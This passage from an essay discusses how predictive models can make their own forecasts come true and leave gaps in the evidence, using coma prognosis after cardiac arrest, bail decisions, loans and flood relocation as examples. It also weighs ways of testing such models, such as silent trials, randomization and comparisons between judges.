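
A test in South Korea avoids much of this problem, because doctors there don't routinely withdraw treatment after cardiac arrest. In *A machine learning framework for multimodal temporal prediction of neurological outcome*, Lim and Kim (2026) trained models on 414 patients at one Seoul hospital, always testing them on patients left out of the training. The best model had an AUC of 0.98. When the threshold was strict enough that no patient with a poor outcome received a favorable forecast, that model identified 52% of those who recovered.

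That is encouraging evidence for a decision to continue treatment. A decision to stop depends on the rate of the opposite error, a hopeless forecast for someone who would recover. Only 131 patients recovered well, and even if the model made no such error among them, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%. The study also covers a single hospital. Doctors' expectations may still have affected the outcomes, since doctors can treat a patient less intensively without withdrawing treatment.

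### Bail decisions

Judges also create gaps in the evidence when they decide whether to release defendants before trial. A court can see whether a released defendant returns, but nobody can see whether a jailed one would have. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Banks have it too, because their records show repayment only for the loans they approved, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. These gaps are obvious, whereas the coma patients' records look complete because each contains a death that seems to confirm the forecast.

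Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gets around this problem using data from New York City, where judges with similar caseloads released different shares of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 fail to return, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants and 12 fail to return. Researchers can have an algorithm choose the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If nine of those 10 failed to return, following the algorithm would have left 80 people free, and nine of them would have failed to return, three fewer than under the strict judge. The researchers know what happened to all 90 because the lenient judge released them.

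"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. This figure is less certain than the paper's comparison between judges because it also relies on estimated outcomes for some jailed defendants. The comparison can't evaluate people whom every judge would jail.

Researchers could use the same approach for coma patients if ambulances took similar patients to hospitals that differed in how soon they withdrew treatment. They would still learn nothing about patients whose treatment every hospital would withdraw.

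### Ways to preserve the evidence, and their costs

In a silent trial, a model makes forecasts that nobody treating the patient can see, so the forecasts can't affect treatment and make themselves come true. Patients lose little from this while nobody knows whether the model is accurate. But doctors still act on existing tests, which can be wrong. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate that one standard test of nerve signals has a false positive rate of 7.7%. Suppose 100 patients could recover, but that test leads doctors to withdraw treatment from eight of them. A new model that correctly predicted all 100 could recover would be recorded as wrong about those eight.

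Keeping the treating doctors unaware of the forecasts is hard, and only 9 of 73 studies in one review of coma prognosis reported doing so. Doctors can also use the model's input data for treatment, since a brain recording might reveal treatable seizures. Mertens and colleagues suggest giving the data to doctors who need it and then removing the patient from the study. *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)*, a 2025 trial protocol, assigns the prognosis to an outside physician who doesn't know which treatment the patient received. That physician makes the prognosis after at least 72 hours and gives no recommendation about withdrawing life support.

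Longer observation reveals some errors, because patients who wake prove the forecast wrong. But it can also lead to survival with severe disability, which many families choose withdrawal to avoid. In the Seoul study, 101 people survived with severe disability and 131 recovered well. A longer wait also occupies an intensive care bed that another patient may need.

The most direct test is to act against the forecast in some randomly chosen cases. If doctors continued treating 10 of the 40 coma patients, they would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one recovery and discovering that the model was unreliable. But if only 1% of the model's forecasts of no recovery were wrong, they would need to treat about 300 patients for a similar chance. Hundreds of families would see treatment continue against credible medical advice, which Mertens and colleagues regard as arguably harmful to the patients.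 The same experiment is far more acceptable at a bank, which can approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom its model would reject.

Some evidence comes without an experiment, when families refuse withdrawal of treatment or doctors disregard a forecast. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) suggest giving these cases more weight in an AI system's training than outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would leave less data to learn from. The patients may also be unusual, since families probably resist withdrawal more often when they see signs of improvement.

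Researchers can avoid the ethical problems of an experiment by using data from countries where doctors rarely withdraw treatment, since patients there would receive continued care anyway. However, hospitals in those countries may differ in other ways, such as how long they attempt resuscitation or how crowded their wards are, so a model that performs well in Seoul still needs testing in Pittsburgh before it is used there.

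Randomly giving some hospitals access to a model can show whether using it increases deaths, even if nobody can identify the individual mistakes. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. They also recommend models that predict each patient's outcome under each possible treatment. At the cancer center, such a model would have shown that patients with fast-growing tumors had the most to lose without radiotherapy. But building it would have required records of similar patients who did and didn't receive radiotherapy, and a hospital that treats everyone has no records of untreated patients.

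### When the decision happens only once

A council that relocates one town can't randomize anything, and it will never have enough outcomes of its own to measure calibration. But it can run a silent trial on other rivers before it decides, compare its town with others that received similar forecasts but stayed, and keep the gauge at the old site running after the move.

The gauge reading alone will not settle which of two flood forecasts was right. Suppose one forecaster gave a 30% chance of a flood and another gave 10%. Having no flood would be only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower forecast (90% against 70%), and a flood would be three times as likely under the higher one.

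The council could learn more by asking both forecasters, before the move, to predict things the move won't affect, such as the river's highest level each winter. It could check those forecasts every year. They would test the forecasters' understanding of ordinary winters better than of extreme floods, but a forecaster that was repeatedly wrong about ordinary winters would lose credibility.

A family deciding whether to stop a patient's treatment can ask whether researchers tested the model on patients whose doctors continued treatment, and whether a few more days of observation could change the forecast. If the patient dies, pathologists can sometimes examine the brain for damage severe enough to have ruled out recovery, but this can't always show whether the patient would have recovered.

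A government that strikes first because an attack was forecast may have even less evidence of whether the forecast was right. It can search captured archives for an invasion plan, but armies draw up many plans that they never use, and a leader who intended to attack may not have put that intention in writing.
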